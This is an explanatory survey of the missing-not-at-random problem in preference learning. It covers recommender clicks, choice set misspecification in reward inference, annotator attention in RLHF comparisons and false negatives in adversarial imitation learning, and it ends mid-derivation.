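# Treating never-chosen options as disliked: the missing-not-at-random problem in preference learning

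## Why an option never chosen is ambiguous evidence

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that works out what people want, usually from what they do. Music and film services, online shops, video apps and some robots depend on it. These systems have fairly good evidence about the options a person picks and much weaker evidence about the rest, which is nearly everything. Someone may play a few hundred tracks from a catalogue of millions, for example. Many systems count the options a person never picked as disliked. This is often a mistake, and statisticians have studied this kind of mistake since the 1970s as a problem of missing data.

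Take one listener who has never played a jazz track. Jazz is then a never-chosen option for that listener, meaning that the service has no record of a pick, whatever the reason. Quite different histories could lie behind the blank:

- The service never offered any jazz.
- It offered some, at the bottom of a screen that the listener didn't scroll through.
- The tracks were unavailable, perhaps because they came only with a dearer subscription.
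- The listener has avoided jazz on a mistaken belief, say that it is all long saxophone solos.
- The listener considered jazz, knew well enough what it was, and refused it.

Only the last is a rejection. Avoidance on a mistaken belief is the awkward case, because the listener really did turn jazz down. But that refusal reveals what the listener thinks jazz is like, and the listener is wrong about that. (The blank may also have nothing to do with choice at all. Someone who plays jazz on vinyl every evening leaves no trace on a streaming service.)

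Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias (2026), in *Retrievable but Unencountered*, give nearly the same list for academic ebooks. A zero in a library's usage figures can mean that the catalogue never displayed the title, that readers overlooked it, that they noticed it and passed it over, or that they read it through a channel the counter missed. One study they review, by Yılmaz and Ünal, covers a Turkish university library that opened 35,624 ebooks to its readers before deciding which to buy. Readers used 2,462 of them. The other 33,162 were also available, so readers may have been uninterested in them or may never have come across most of them, and the usage figures can't show which. Libraries still treat zeros like these as grounds for dropping a title.

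The library has no record of exposure, meaning whether an option actually came before a person who could then take it or refuse it. Online services have better records, but these are also incomplete. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) audited six months of logs from a mobile news app. The logs held 95,143 recommended items, each an article that the app had put on a reader's list for the day, but they did not show whether the article reached the screen or whether the reader noticed it. Readers could also find articles in other ways, such as through headlines, category tabs, search and notifications. The day's list contained the article a reader clicked in 11.29% of cases, compared with 9.13% for a baseline drawn from the same day's pool of candidates. Treating a log of recommendations as a record of exposure therefore counts items that were listed but never seen, and misses items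 that readers found elsewhere in the app.

### Learning from one-sided records

Clicks, views and purchases are implicit feedback, which records what people chose but not what they disliked. Star ratings are explicit feedback, because a viewer can give one star as easily as five. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, by Hu, Koren and Volinsky, describes a television recommender built from viewing habits alone, and lists the absence of negative feedback first among the peculiarities of such data. A person who didn't watch a show may dislike it, may never have heard of it, or may have been busy when it was on. Viewing records are also noisy, since a television can play to a sleeping viewer. But a completed viewing is at least some evidence that the person liked the show, whereas not watching it might not be evidence of any preference.

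Such records are a case of what computer scientists call positive-unlabeled data, in which some examples are known positives and the rest are an unsorted mix of positives and negatives. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled data*, give the example of medical records, which list the diseases doctors have diagnosed in a patient but usually not the ones the patient doesn't have. Many people with diabetes are undiagnosed, so a learner that treated everyone without a diagnosis as healthy would learn to predict who goes to the doctor as well as who has diabetes.

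An example can therefore lack a label for two reasons: it is negative, or it is positive and the labelling process passed it by. Bekker and Davis write the chance that a positive example does get its label as

$$e(x) = \Pr(s = 1 \mid y = 1, x),$$

where $y = 1$ marks a true positive, $s = 1$ marks a labeled one, and $x$ stands for the example's known attributes. This is the propensity. For a person and an option, the propensity is the probability that the person's response to the option gets recorded, and in click data that is usually just the probability of exposure.

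Robotics meets the same difficulty in reward inference, which means working out what someone values from their behaviour. The "reward" is a numerical score for actions or outcomes, and the aim is to find scores that make sense of what the person did. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, survey the behaviour that researchers have used for this, from demonstrations of a task to a person pushing the robot away or switching it off. They treat all of it as choice, often implicit. The best-known form of reward inference, inverse reinforcement learning, starts from demonstrations. It has no unique answer: as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, many reward functions can produce the same observed behaviour. (A function that scores every action equally is consistent with any behaviour whatever.)

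A choice is evidence about a person's values only when compared with the options they passed up. The learner therefore has to assume a choice set, the options the person was choosing among. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines what happens when the assumed set is wrong. If it includes a route the person had never heard of, the learner counts that route as one they turned down.

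### Three ways for data to go missing

The listener who never played jazz has, or would have on hearing it, some response to jazz that the service hasn't recorded. Whether this gap causes problems depends on why the response is missing. Rubin showed in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) when an analyst can ignore the reason, and statisticians still use the three categories of missing data that grew out of that work.

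Data are missing completely at random when every value has the same chance of being absent. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale whose battery has run out. The lost weights are no heavier or lighter than the others, so losing them shrinks the dataset without biasing it.

"Missing at random" is a confusing name for a weaker condition, in which the chance that a value is missing varies but the observed data fully account for the variation. *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) illustrates this with blood pressure. Doctors measure it more often in older patients and in those with cardiovascular disease, who also tend to have higher pressure, so the recorded readings are higher than the missing ones would be. But the records also contain age and disease. In the paper's simulated data,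 80% of readings were missing among young people without cardiovascular disease and only 10% among elderly people with it. Recorded and missing readings differed overall but were alike among people of similar age and disease status, so an analyst who compares within those groups can recover the true distribution of blood pressure.

Data are missing not at random (MNAR) when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after allowing for everything observed. Bhaskaran and Smeeth give the example of body mass index. A doctor can see that a patient is overweight and is more likely to weigh them because of it. Among patients with otherwise identical records, those with a recorded weight will therefore still tend to be heavier, and adjusting for the recorded facts can't remove this difference.

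An analyst can't tell from the data alone whether values are missing at random, because the test would require the missing values. The analyst has to judge this from outside knowledge of how the gaps arose. This matters because Rubin's result lets an analyst using likelihood-based or Bayesian methods ignore the cause of the gaps only if the data are missing at random and the parameters governing the gaps are distinct from the ones the analyst wants to learn. Data missing not at random (MNAR) fail the first condition.

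Preference data usually fail it too. People rate the films they chose to watch, and they choose what they expect to like. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) gives this as a reason for caution about film ratings. Implicit feedback has the dependence built in, because a service can log that a listener played a track but not that they had heard of it and didn't want it, so every negative response is missing. Bekker and Davis point out that this holds even under the mildest labelling process they consider, where each positive has the same chance of a label. Labels are then missing completely at random among the positives but always missing among the negatives.

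### Selection by the system and by the person

Users and the recommender system both affect which responses get recorded. In *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) define selection bias as the bias that arises when users choose which items to rate. Exposure bias arises when users see only some of the items, so a missing interaction doesn't always mean dislike.

A company can log which tracks its software showed and why. If the software picked them using only recorded facts, such as the listener's age and past plays, an analyst can use those facts to adjust for the gaps in the data that the software caused. The company could even show some tracks at random. But it has no record of why a listener opened one album and not another, and those reasons include the taste it is trying to measure.

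In practice, taste affects exposure in several ways. Chen and colleagues list the person's own searches among the causes of exposure, and people search for what they already want. Friends, communities, location and an item's popularity also influence what people see, and the service shows them items it predicts they'll like. This dependence on taste complicates the calculation that follows.

### How much a missing click is worth

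*Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues, 2019) starts from a simple model. A person clicks an option exactly when they are exposed to it and it is relevant, meaning that they would want it if exposed to it. If the probability of exposure is $\theta$ and the probability of relevance is $\gamma$, the probability of a click is $\theta\gamma$.

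Suppose the chance that our listener likes jazz is 0.30, the chance that the service showed the track was 0.10, and the listener didn't click. Either the listener likes jazz and never saw the track, which has probability 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, or the listener doesn't like jazz, which has probability 0.70. The chance of liking jazz given no click is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.70), or about 0.28, which is only slightly lower than the original 0.30.

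Now let the chance of exposure be 0.90. The probability that the listener likes jazz and missed the track falls to 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03, and the chance of liking jazz given no click is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.70), about 0.04. In general,

$$\Pr(\text{likes} \mid \text{no click}) = \frac{\gamma(1-\theta)}{1-\gamma\theta}.$$

| Chance the service showed the track | Chance of liking jazz, given no click |
|---|---|
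| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0.90 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 |

The absence of a click multiplies the odds of liking by $1-\theta$. The odds therefore fall by the fraction $\theta$, and in this sense the absence of a click is evidence of dislike only in proportion to exposure.

The ends of the table correspond to two opposite errors. Counting every unchosen option as disliked amounts to setting exposure to 1. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) finds this assumption implicit in ordinary training on logged feedback. Ignoring unchosen options amounts to setting exposure to 0. A learner trained only on plays could then fit its data perfectly by predicting that everyone likes everything. Hu and colleagues reject this approach for implicit feedback because it leaves only positives, and they expect most of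 the negative evidence to be in the missing data.

The first error does more harm when exposure varies. If every track had the same chance of being shown, click rates would be too low for every track but would still rank the tracks correctly. Bekker and Davis report the corresponding property of positive-unlabeled data, which they credit to earlier work. When exposure is unequal, the ranking can also be wrong. Say 30% of listeners would like a jazz track and the service shows it to 10% of them, while 10% would like a pop track and the service shows it to 90% of them. The jazz track gets clicks from 3% of listeners and the pop track from 9%, so the pop track looks three times as popular even though only a third as many listeners would like it.

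The model is based on two assumptions. The first is that listeners play every liked track they see. If they play only half of them, then at 0.90 exposure a missing click lowers the chance of liking jazz to about 0.19 rather than 0.04. The second is that exposure and relevance are independent, given what the service has recorded about the person and the track. *Adversarial Counterfactual Learning and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2020) identifies this as a hidden assumption that rarely holds, since the recorded facts would have to include everything that affects both exposure and taste.

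Suppose the service already predicts tastes fairly well, and shows the jazz track to 60% of the people who would like it and 10% of the people who wouldn't. Average exposure is 0.25. A learner that used this average in the formula would estimate a 0.24 chance that someone who didn't click likes jazz. The correct figure is 0.15, because the formula should use the exposure rate among people who would like the track, and nobody knows in advance who they are.

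A click rate alone can't separate how many people saw a track from how many would like it. A rate of 3% fits both a track that 30% of people would like and 10% saw, and a track that everyone saw and 3% liked. Bekker and Davis describe the same problem for positive-unlabeled data, where labels may be scarce because positives are rare or because positives are rarely labelled. Any correction therefore needs information or assumptions beyond the clicks. This applies both to modelling exposure in click logs and to inverse propensity weighting, which counts each recorded response 1/propensity times to represent similar responses that went unrecorded.

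## A shopper who never noticed the cheaper product

The same difficulty can arise with only two products on a shelf. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan describe a robot that watches someone buy peanuts. The supermarket stocks an expensive packet with flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer packet with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. The robot assumes the shopper considered both, so it infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

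The robot's reasoning would be fine if the shopper had seen both packets. But the robot wrongly includes the unnoticed packet in the shopper's choice set, so the formula that robots commonly use to infer rewards gives it a false belief about the shopper's taste.

### How an unseen option becomes a refusal

The formula assumes that people usually pick the better option but sometimes slip. In this model, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability that a person picks option $c$ from choice set $C$ is

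$$\Pr(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r_\theta(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r_\theta(c'))}.$$

Here $\theta$ is a hypothesis about what the person values, and $r_\theta(c)$ is the reward they would get from option $c$ if the hypothesis were true. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably they pick the best option. If $\beta$ is zero they choose at random, and if it is high they almost always pick the best one.

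The options the person didn't pick appear only in the denominator. If a hypothesis gives one of them a high reward, the denominator grows and the observed choice becomes less probable, so the robot lowers its confidence in that hypothesis. The formula has no term for whether the person looked at an option, so an unseen option in $C$ counts as refused.

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that the shopper prefers the flashy packet, A, by one unit of reward or prefers the cheap packet, B, by one unit. A shopper who considers both packets will buy A with probability $e/(1+e)$, about 0.73, under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second. Each purchase of A therefore multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by $e$, or about 2.7. After five purchases of A, the odds are $e^5$, about 148 to 1, and the robot assigns a probability of 99.3% to the shopper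 preferring A.

Now suppose the robot knows that the shopper has only ever seen A. Someone with a single option takes it whatever their tastes, so both hypotheses give each purchase a probability of 1. The robot stays at 50% after five purchases, and more purchases would not change that.

A robot could also be unsure whether the shopper noticed B. Suppose it assigns a 20% chance that the shopper noticed B on all five trips and an 80% chance that they never did. The probability of five purchases of A is then $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.73^5$, about 0.84, if the shopper prefers A, and about 0.80 if they prefer B. The robot ends up about 51% sure that the shopper prefers A.

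More purchases won't help this robot much. A shopper who was weighing up both packets would probably have bought B at least once, so buying only A is evidence that the shopper didn't notice B. After five purchases, the probability that the shopper noticed B has dropped from 20% to under 3%, and with more purchases of A, the robot's belief about taste moves back towards 50%. This assumes that the shopper notices B either every time or never. If the shopper instead had a separate 20% chance of noticing B on each trip, five purchases would raise that belief to about 63%, and further purchases would keep raising it.

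### Five ways to get the choice set wrong

Freedman, Shah and Dragan used simulations to measure how much harm a wrong choice set does. They sorted the possible errors by how the robot's assumed set relates to the person's real one, and by whether the best option was in the person's set at all. They left out cases where the person picks something outside the robot's set, because the robot would then see a choice it had thought impossible and could fall back on some safe default. That leaves five classes:

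| Class | Robot's assumed set | Was the best option in the person's real set? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Includes extra options | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Leaves out some and includes extra ones | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Includes extra options | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Leaves out some and includes extra ones | No | 2.059 |

(There is no B1. If the robot's set contains nothing beyond the person's, it can't contain a best option that the person lacked.)

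The simulations used four gridworlds, toy environments in which a robot moves from square to square. Each grid was 20 by 20 squares, with the goal in the bottom-right corner. Every square had a "lava" value between 0 and 1. The true reward depended on the lava crossed, on reaching the goal and on a fixed penalty per step. The robot knew how much the goal was worth but had to infer the weights for lava and steps.

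In each run, a simulated person demonstrated the best route in their choice set. The robot inferred the weights from this demonstration, first using the person's real choice set and then using a wrong one, and planned a route from each estimate. Regret is how much worse the second route scored than the first under the true reward. It can be negative, because one demonstration leaves even a correctly informed robot uncertain, and a wrong choice set sometimes moves its estimate closer to the truth by chance. The researchers drew the choice sets at random, with six pairs per class in each grid, for a total of 24 runs per class.

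The median regret was zero in all five classes, so a wrong choice set often made no difference to how well the robot did. The averages differ because of the bad runs. The worst were in B3, where the largest regret was 24.7, compared with 1.6 in B2 and 1.2 in A3. In one B3 example, the person had considered only two routes, both poor, and picked the one with slightly less lava. The other routes in the robot's set were all shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked long routes and lava. The B3 average of 2.059 is a rough figure because it depends on a few very bad runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 over 24 runs.

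The peanut shopper belongs in B2 if they would have preferred the cheap packet, because the robot's set then includes an extra option that is also the best one. If they would have bought the flashy packet anyway, the case is A2, and the robot's conclusion happens to be right. B2 did much less damage than B3 on average. According to the paper, this is because a person who considered at least two options picked the better one, and the robot's larger set also contains the worse one, so the robot can't conclude that they picked the worst option available.

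But the peanut shopper considered only one packet, so this protection doesn't apply. Their purchase was the worst option in the robot's set, and the robot in the calculation above ends up assigning 99.3% probability to the opposite of the truth. B2 is a mild error on average, but only if the shopper actually compared some options.

The researchers also tried a less artificial version of B2 in a fifth gridworld. People tend to take "goal" to mean "end", so the simulated person considered only routes that finished at the goal. For the robot, the goal was one feature among several. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person didn't think of it and demonstrated a long route through lava instead. The robot treated the lava-free route as rejected and inferred badly wrong weights, with a regret of 0.666. This is nearly three times the B2 average, though it is a single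 case in a different grid.

### Is it safer to assume too many options?

The figures for A1 and A2 are mirror images, and a theorem in the paper explains why. If the robot's set and the person's set are equally likely to be generated the other way round, and the person would make the same choice from either, then the expected regret is zero. This is because swapping the sets turns any regret into an equal gain.

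The theorem offers little reassurance about the peanuts, because it requires the shopper to choose the same packet from either set, and a shopper who would have switched to the cheap packet on seeing it doesn't meet that condition. The symmetry is also doubtful in practice. A designer who takes a shop's stock list as the choice set will nearly always include too many options, because shoppers overlook things on the shelf far more often than they buy things that aren't there.

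Freedman, Shah and Dragan suggest that designers who are unsure should lean towards a large choice set, which makes the harmless A2 error more likely and the disastrous B3 error less likely. They also suggest that a robot could check odd-looking choices with the person, which would settle the peanut case with one question. They acknowledge that their environments were toys and that random choice sets are not a realistic model of what people overlook. But there are theoretical reasons to expect trouble outside toy environments too. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, analysed a wide class of models of how people act on their preferences, and found that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Their result doesn't establish how often this happens.

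Economists, who have used the Boltzmann formula for decades under the name multinomial logit, warn against including options that people never had. *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2020) explains that doing so makes the estimates inconsistent, meaning that they stay wrong however much data is collected. Leaving out options that people did have doesn't necessarily cause this problem. In a logit model, how often a person picks tea relative to coffee doesn't depend on whether juice is also on offer, so an analyst can ignore the juice and still get the ratio right. But if the analyst includes juice when the person never had it, the model can fit the lack of juice choices only by giving juice a low value.

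Crawford and colleagues measured the error in a simulation. A thousand people each made ten choices among up to five products, and the true weight on the products' one measured attribute was 2. The analyst always assumed that all five products were available. When 10% of people had one random product missing, the estimated weight was too low by 0.22. When 30% of people had only two products to choose from, it was too low by 1.14, more than half the true value. The error was larger when the missing product was a person's favourite rather than a random one. With 10% of people affected, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.74, depending on how much better the favourite was.

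These findings are compatible with the gridworld results. The gridworld experiments scored what a robot did after a single demonstration, and a robot can get a weight somewhat wrong and still plan a good route. The economists measured the weights themselves, over thousands of choices. Assuming a large set therefore seems reasonable for a robot that has seen one or two demonstrations from someone who probably considered the best option. It seems much riskier for a company with years of purchase records, because a false belief like the peanut robot's gets stronger with every purchase.

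Using a smaller set requires the analyst to know some options that the person really considered. Crawford and colleagues propose using past purchases, because someone who has bought a product must know it exists. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022), in *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)*, corrected a mistake in their first version of the method. The set has to be one that the analyst would have built whichever of its members the person had chosen. If someone bought product 1 and then product 2, the only fair comparison is with buying product 2 and then product 1. The set can't include buying product 1 twice, because if the person had done that, the analyst would never have put product 2 in the set.

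The corrected paper applies the method to real purchases of chocolate bars. Advertising, like flashy packaging, can make people value a bar more, and it can also just bring the bar to their attention. When the economists assumed that everyone considered every bar, a one-standard-deviation increase in advertising seemed to add 52.5 pence to a bar's value, in a market where the average price was 58 pence. When they compared each purchase only with bars the person had bought in the past year, the figure fell to 25.9 pence. Nobody knows the true figure, but if people did consider every bar, the two estimates should agree apart from sampling error. For advertising, a statistical test rejected this for everyone in the sample.

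The other main approach is to average over the choice sets a person might have had, weighting each by its probability, as the unsure peanut robot did. This quickly gets harder as the number of products grows. With ten products, 512 possible sets contain any given purchase, and the analyst needs a believable probability for each.

Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, try a third approach with data from an online wine shop. They note that a comparison between two wines is informative only if the customer considered both, and they give more weight to comparisons between wines that seldom come up. Their method predicted purchases better than a popularity benchmark did. However, they build the comparisons by assuming that a customer prefers every category of wine they bought to every category they didn't. Weighting changes how much a comparison counts but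 can't correct a false one, so a wine the customer never came across is still treated as less preferred than the one they bought.

How much this matters depends on how often people overlook options, which seems to vary a lot between markets. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, studied how households choose the deductible on their car insurance, which is the part of a claim they pay themselves. They assumed only that each household considered some minimum number of options, at least two, and let the options it considered depend on its tastes in any way. Because these assumptions are so weak, the data usually narrow preferences only to a range. Even so, more than three in four households made choices that the model could explain only if they had not considered every available deductible. Allowing for limited choice sets also meant that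 fairly low levels of risk aversion were enough to explain the data, whereas earlier studies had often found implausibly high levels.

Shoppers choosing among a handful of familiar brands may miss much less. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) looks at purchases from five groups of brands, including Kellogg, Quaker and store brands. Its estimates suggest that most shoppers considered almost all of them, although some considered only one.

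### When both options are on the screen

Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT seem to have a way around all this. To train a chatbot with human feedback, they show a person two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, so that its scores predict these judgments. The usual formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that the person prefers answer 1 to answer 0 as

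$$\Pr(1 \succ 0) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_0)}}.$$

This is the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$ and a choice set of two. The developer knows the choice set exactly, having put both answers on the screen. The losing answer was available and wasn't chosen, so the peanut error can't occur in its simple form.

The method still leaves out every answer that the chatbot didn't generate. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses of paired comparisons, which leave no room for preferences that neither answer prompts. Suppose someone would like the chatbot to ask what they mean before answering, but neither answer includes a question. Whichever answer they pick, the data won't record that preference. If a later version of the chatbot asks a question, the reward model has to score it by extrapolating from quite different answers. This is better than the peanut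 case in one respect, because the data contain no false refusal. The score could be too high or too low.

Even a recorded choice between two visible answers may reveal little about what the person values. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often make such choices without holding a real opinion, or make one up on the spot. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

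### Differences that nobody notices

A person can also see both answers and miss the difference between them. One answer might contain a subtle factual error, for example, and a hurried reader will judge the two on length and fluency. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by writing the log odds of choosing one answer over the other as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is how much better the person would judge the answer to be after careful thought, $\beta$ is how much attention they pay to the difference, and $\eta$ is any default tendency, such as a liking for whichever answer comes first. Unlike the $\beta$ in the peanut example, this one can change from one comparison to the next.

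A nearly even split of votes can then come about in two ways. The answers may be *close*, meaning about equally good, or the difference may be *hidden*, meaning one answer is much better but people can't easily tell. A difference of 0.1 with full attention ($\beta = 1$) and a difference of 2 with almost none ($\beta = 0.05$) both give log odds of 0.1, or a vote of about 52.5% to 47.5%. The Bradley–Terry model treats both pairs as nearly tied. This mistake is milder than the one about the peanuts, where the robot became confident of something false, but it could be serious for safety because the most harmful errors may be the hardest to spot.

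Uneven attention can also lead a model to rank answers in the wrong order. Xing gives an example with three answers whose true values are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. People struggle to see why A is better than B or C, and choose it only 60% of the time against each. B's advantage over C is obvious, so 88% choose B. The majority picks the better answer in every pair, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all three results ranks B above A. This is because the model gives each answer a single score, and B's score must be high to fit its lopsided win over C.

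More votes won't fix this. Xing proves that any set of values for the answers can fit any pattern of votes exactly, given suitable defaults. With no defaults, the analyst can tell from the votes which answer in each pair is better, but not by how much, because a large gap in value with low attention can produce the same votes as a small gap with high attention. Clicks have the same kind of problem, since a low rate could mean that few people saw a track or that few liked it. Even when the analyst knows how low attention is, halving it means collecting about four times as many votes to find out which of two answers is better.

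Xing then looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. If each chatbot had a single underlying score, the log odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A would add up to zero, since each score is added once and subtracted once. Xing dropped ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes across 74 pairs and 32 chatbots. The part of the pattern that no set of scores could explain was 4.2%. Chance alone would produce about 2.5%, and would exceed 3.5% only one time in twenty.

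So a single score per chatbot doesn't quite fit the votes, although the misfit is small. It weakens when ties count as half a win each, and in one version of that analysis it is not statistically significant. The misfit is also little evidence for attention in particular, because the votes came from many people asking about many things, and pooling different tastes can produce the same kind of loop. Xing acknowledges this and calls the result consistent with the attention theory but not unique evidence for it.

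A second test used a simpler task with known right answers. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice gave information about which bar was closer but almost none about how much closer. Response times gave some information about the size of the difference, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Xing suggests that developers record response times for this reason. This seems worth trying, but people in this test could see both bars. A reader who misses a factual error may have no reason to slow down, in which case the response time won't reveal the error either.

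### Comparisons that never take place

Several recent papers treat chatbot comparisons as a problem in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what would have happened under different conditions. A reward model has to predict what someone would have said about a pair of answers they weren't shown. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out conditions under which this is possible. One condition, called positivity, is that every combination of a prompt and two answers had some chance of coming up. There are far too many possible texts for this to hold literally, so they replace it with a weaker requirement that every combination of the *features* people care about has some chance of appearing, and that the reward model can recognise those features.

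Even that is demanding, since good features tend to occur together. In UltraFeedback, a public dataset of chatbot answers, scores for truthfulness and for following instructions have a correlation of 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built training sets with different correlations between the two, and generated the preferences from a formula that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight. They then tested the reward models on answers where the more truthful ones tended to follow instructions badly. Accuracy was 64.5% when the two features had been uncorrelated in training, 59.7% at a correlation of 0.6, and 57.8% at 0.9. On new answers that resembled the training data, accuracy stayed between 67% and 70%, so a developer who tested only on such answers would have missed most of the problem.

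In another experiment, one group of simulated users cared about helpfulness and wrote ordinary requests, while the other cared about harmlessness and wrote prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. Three reward models had to predict how each group would judge answers to the other group's prompts. When the groups never wrote each other's kind of prompt in training, all three models scored just under 55%, barely better than guessing. Accuracy rose when the training data included some of these prompts, and a model designed to ignore the type of prompt improved the most. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that better model design can't solve the problem alone, and that developers should deliberately collect comparisons with unusual combinations of features.

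Rankings of whole chatbots have a similar gap. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry formula but still needs every pair of chatbots to have some chance of being compared on any given prompt. In Xing's test, only 74 of the 496 possible pairs among 32 chatbots had at least 100 decisive votes. A Bradley–Terry ranking fills in the rest by assuming that each chatbot has a single score, an assumption that Xing's test rejected.

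The method also requires votes to be missing at random, given the prompt. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that this assumption can fail because developers show some answers more often than others and annotators may avoid rating long or difficult ones. A developer can adjust for length, but votes are missing not at random if annotators skip a pair because they dislike both answers or can't see any difference between them.

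## Robots trained to count undemonstrated behaviour as failure

The peanut robot went wrong because it assumed too much about what the shopper had considered. Some imitation learning methods make the same mistake more directly, by labelling everything the expert didn't do as a failure. In imitation learning, a robot learns a task from demonstrations by an expert, which may be a person or an already trained program.

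Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, trains the robot to predict what the expert would do in each situation. Small errors add up, and once the robot drifts into a situation the expert never faced, it has no example to follow.

Adversarial imitation, introduced in 2016, deals with this by letting the robot practise. The robot attempts the task, and a classifier learns to tell its attempts from the demonstrations. The more an attempt looks like the expert's work to the classifier, the more reward the robot gets. The robot adjusts, the classifier trains again on the new attempts, and so on. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026), which still builds on this method, gives the classifier's objective as

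$$\max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{robot}}[\log(1 - D(s,a))],$$

where $D(s,a)$ is the classifier's score, between 0 and 1, for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The first term favours high scores for whatever the expert did, and the second favours low scores for whatever the robot did. Neither depends on whether the robot did the task well.

### How a good grip scores the same as a miss

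Suppose the expert always lifts a banana by gripping it from the left, although gripping it from the right works just as well. In 100 early attempts, the robot grips the banana from the left 20 times and from the right 20 times, and misses 60 times.

The best possible classifier scores each behaviour by dividing its frequency among the demonstrations by the sum of its frequencies among the demonstrations and the attempts. The left grip scores 1/(1 + 0.2), or 0.83. The right grip scores 0/(0 + 0.2), or zero, and so does a miss. Under a common reward formula, $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the score, a left grip earns about 1.8 and the other two earn nothing, so the robot learns that gripping from the right is as bad as missing.

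Even the left grip earns less reward as the robot improves. Once every attempt is a left grip, the classifier receives the same behaviour under both labels, so its score for the left grip falls to 0.5 and the reward falls to about 0.7.

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) uses no classifier. It gives a reward of 1 to every demonstrated step and 0 to every step the robot takes itself, and trains on equal amounts of each. In the banana example, the left grip then has an average reward of 0.83, while the right grip and the miss have zero. If the robot comes to use only left grips, their average reward falls to 0.5. Reddy and colleagues note this decay, and found that it did no harm if they stopped training once the learner's error had levelled off.

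SQIL outperformed behavioural cloning and was competitive with adversarial imitation on a range of video games and simulated robots. So the zero rewards may do little harm when the aim is only to copy the expert, since a robot that always grips the banana from the left still lifts it. They matter more if something blocks the left side, or if a designer treats the rewards as a record of what the expert values.

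The labels can also make it harder for the robot to learn the demonstrated behaviour. When most of its attempts succeed, the classifier can distinguish them from successful demonstrations only by irrelevant details. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured the effect in a simulated room where a robot follows instructions such as "go to the yellow key". They used the true outcomes to remove successful attempts from the classifier's negative examples, and changed nothing else. With about 2,000 demonstrations, the robot's success rate rose from 52.3% to 99.5%. With 64 times as many, it rose only from 98.7% to 99.7%, so labelling successes as failures did the most harm when demonstrations were scarce.

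A designer who knew the true outcomes wouldn't need to learn a reward, so this could identify the problem but not solve it in practice. For practical use, the researchers created examples of failure by pairing the robot's attempts with the wrong instructions. Walking to the yellow key is almost certainly a failure if the instruction was to pick up a box. Together with a second classifier that recognised unfinished attempts, this brought success to at least 96.5% on all three main tasks, even with the smallest sets of demonstrations. This method works only where the robot can have several different goals.

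### Treating the robot's attempts as unsorted

Xu and Denil propose a more general fix in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019). They argue that the demonstrations are known successes and the robot's attempts are an unsorted mix of successes and failures, so the problem is one of learning from positive-unlabeled data.

Let $\eta$ be the share of successes among the robot's attempts. For any set of examples, let $L_1$ be the average penalty for failing to score them as successes, and $L_0$ the average penalty for failing to score them as failures. If someone had sorted the attempts, the classifier's loss would be

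$$\eta\, L_1(\text{successes}) + (1-\eta)\, L_0(\text{failures}).$$

The demonstrations can stand in for the successes, but there is no set of known failures. The attempts, however, contain successes and failures in known proportions, so

$$L_0(\text{attempts}) = \eta\, L_0(\text{successes}) + (1-\eta)\, L_0(\text{failures}).$$

Rearranging this, and again using the demonstrations in place of the successes, gives

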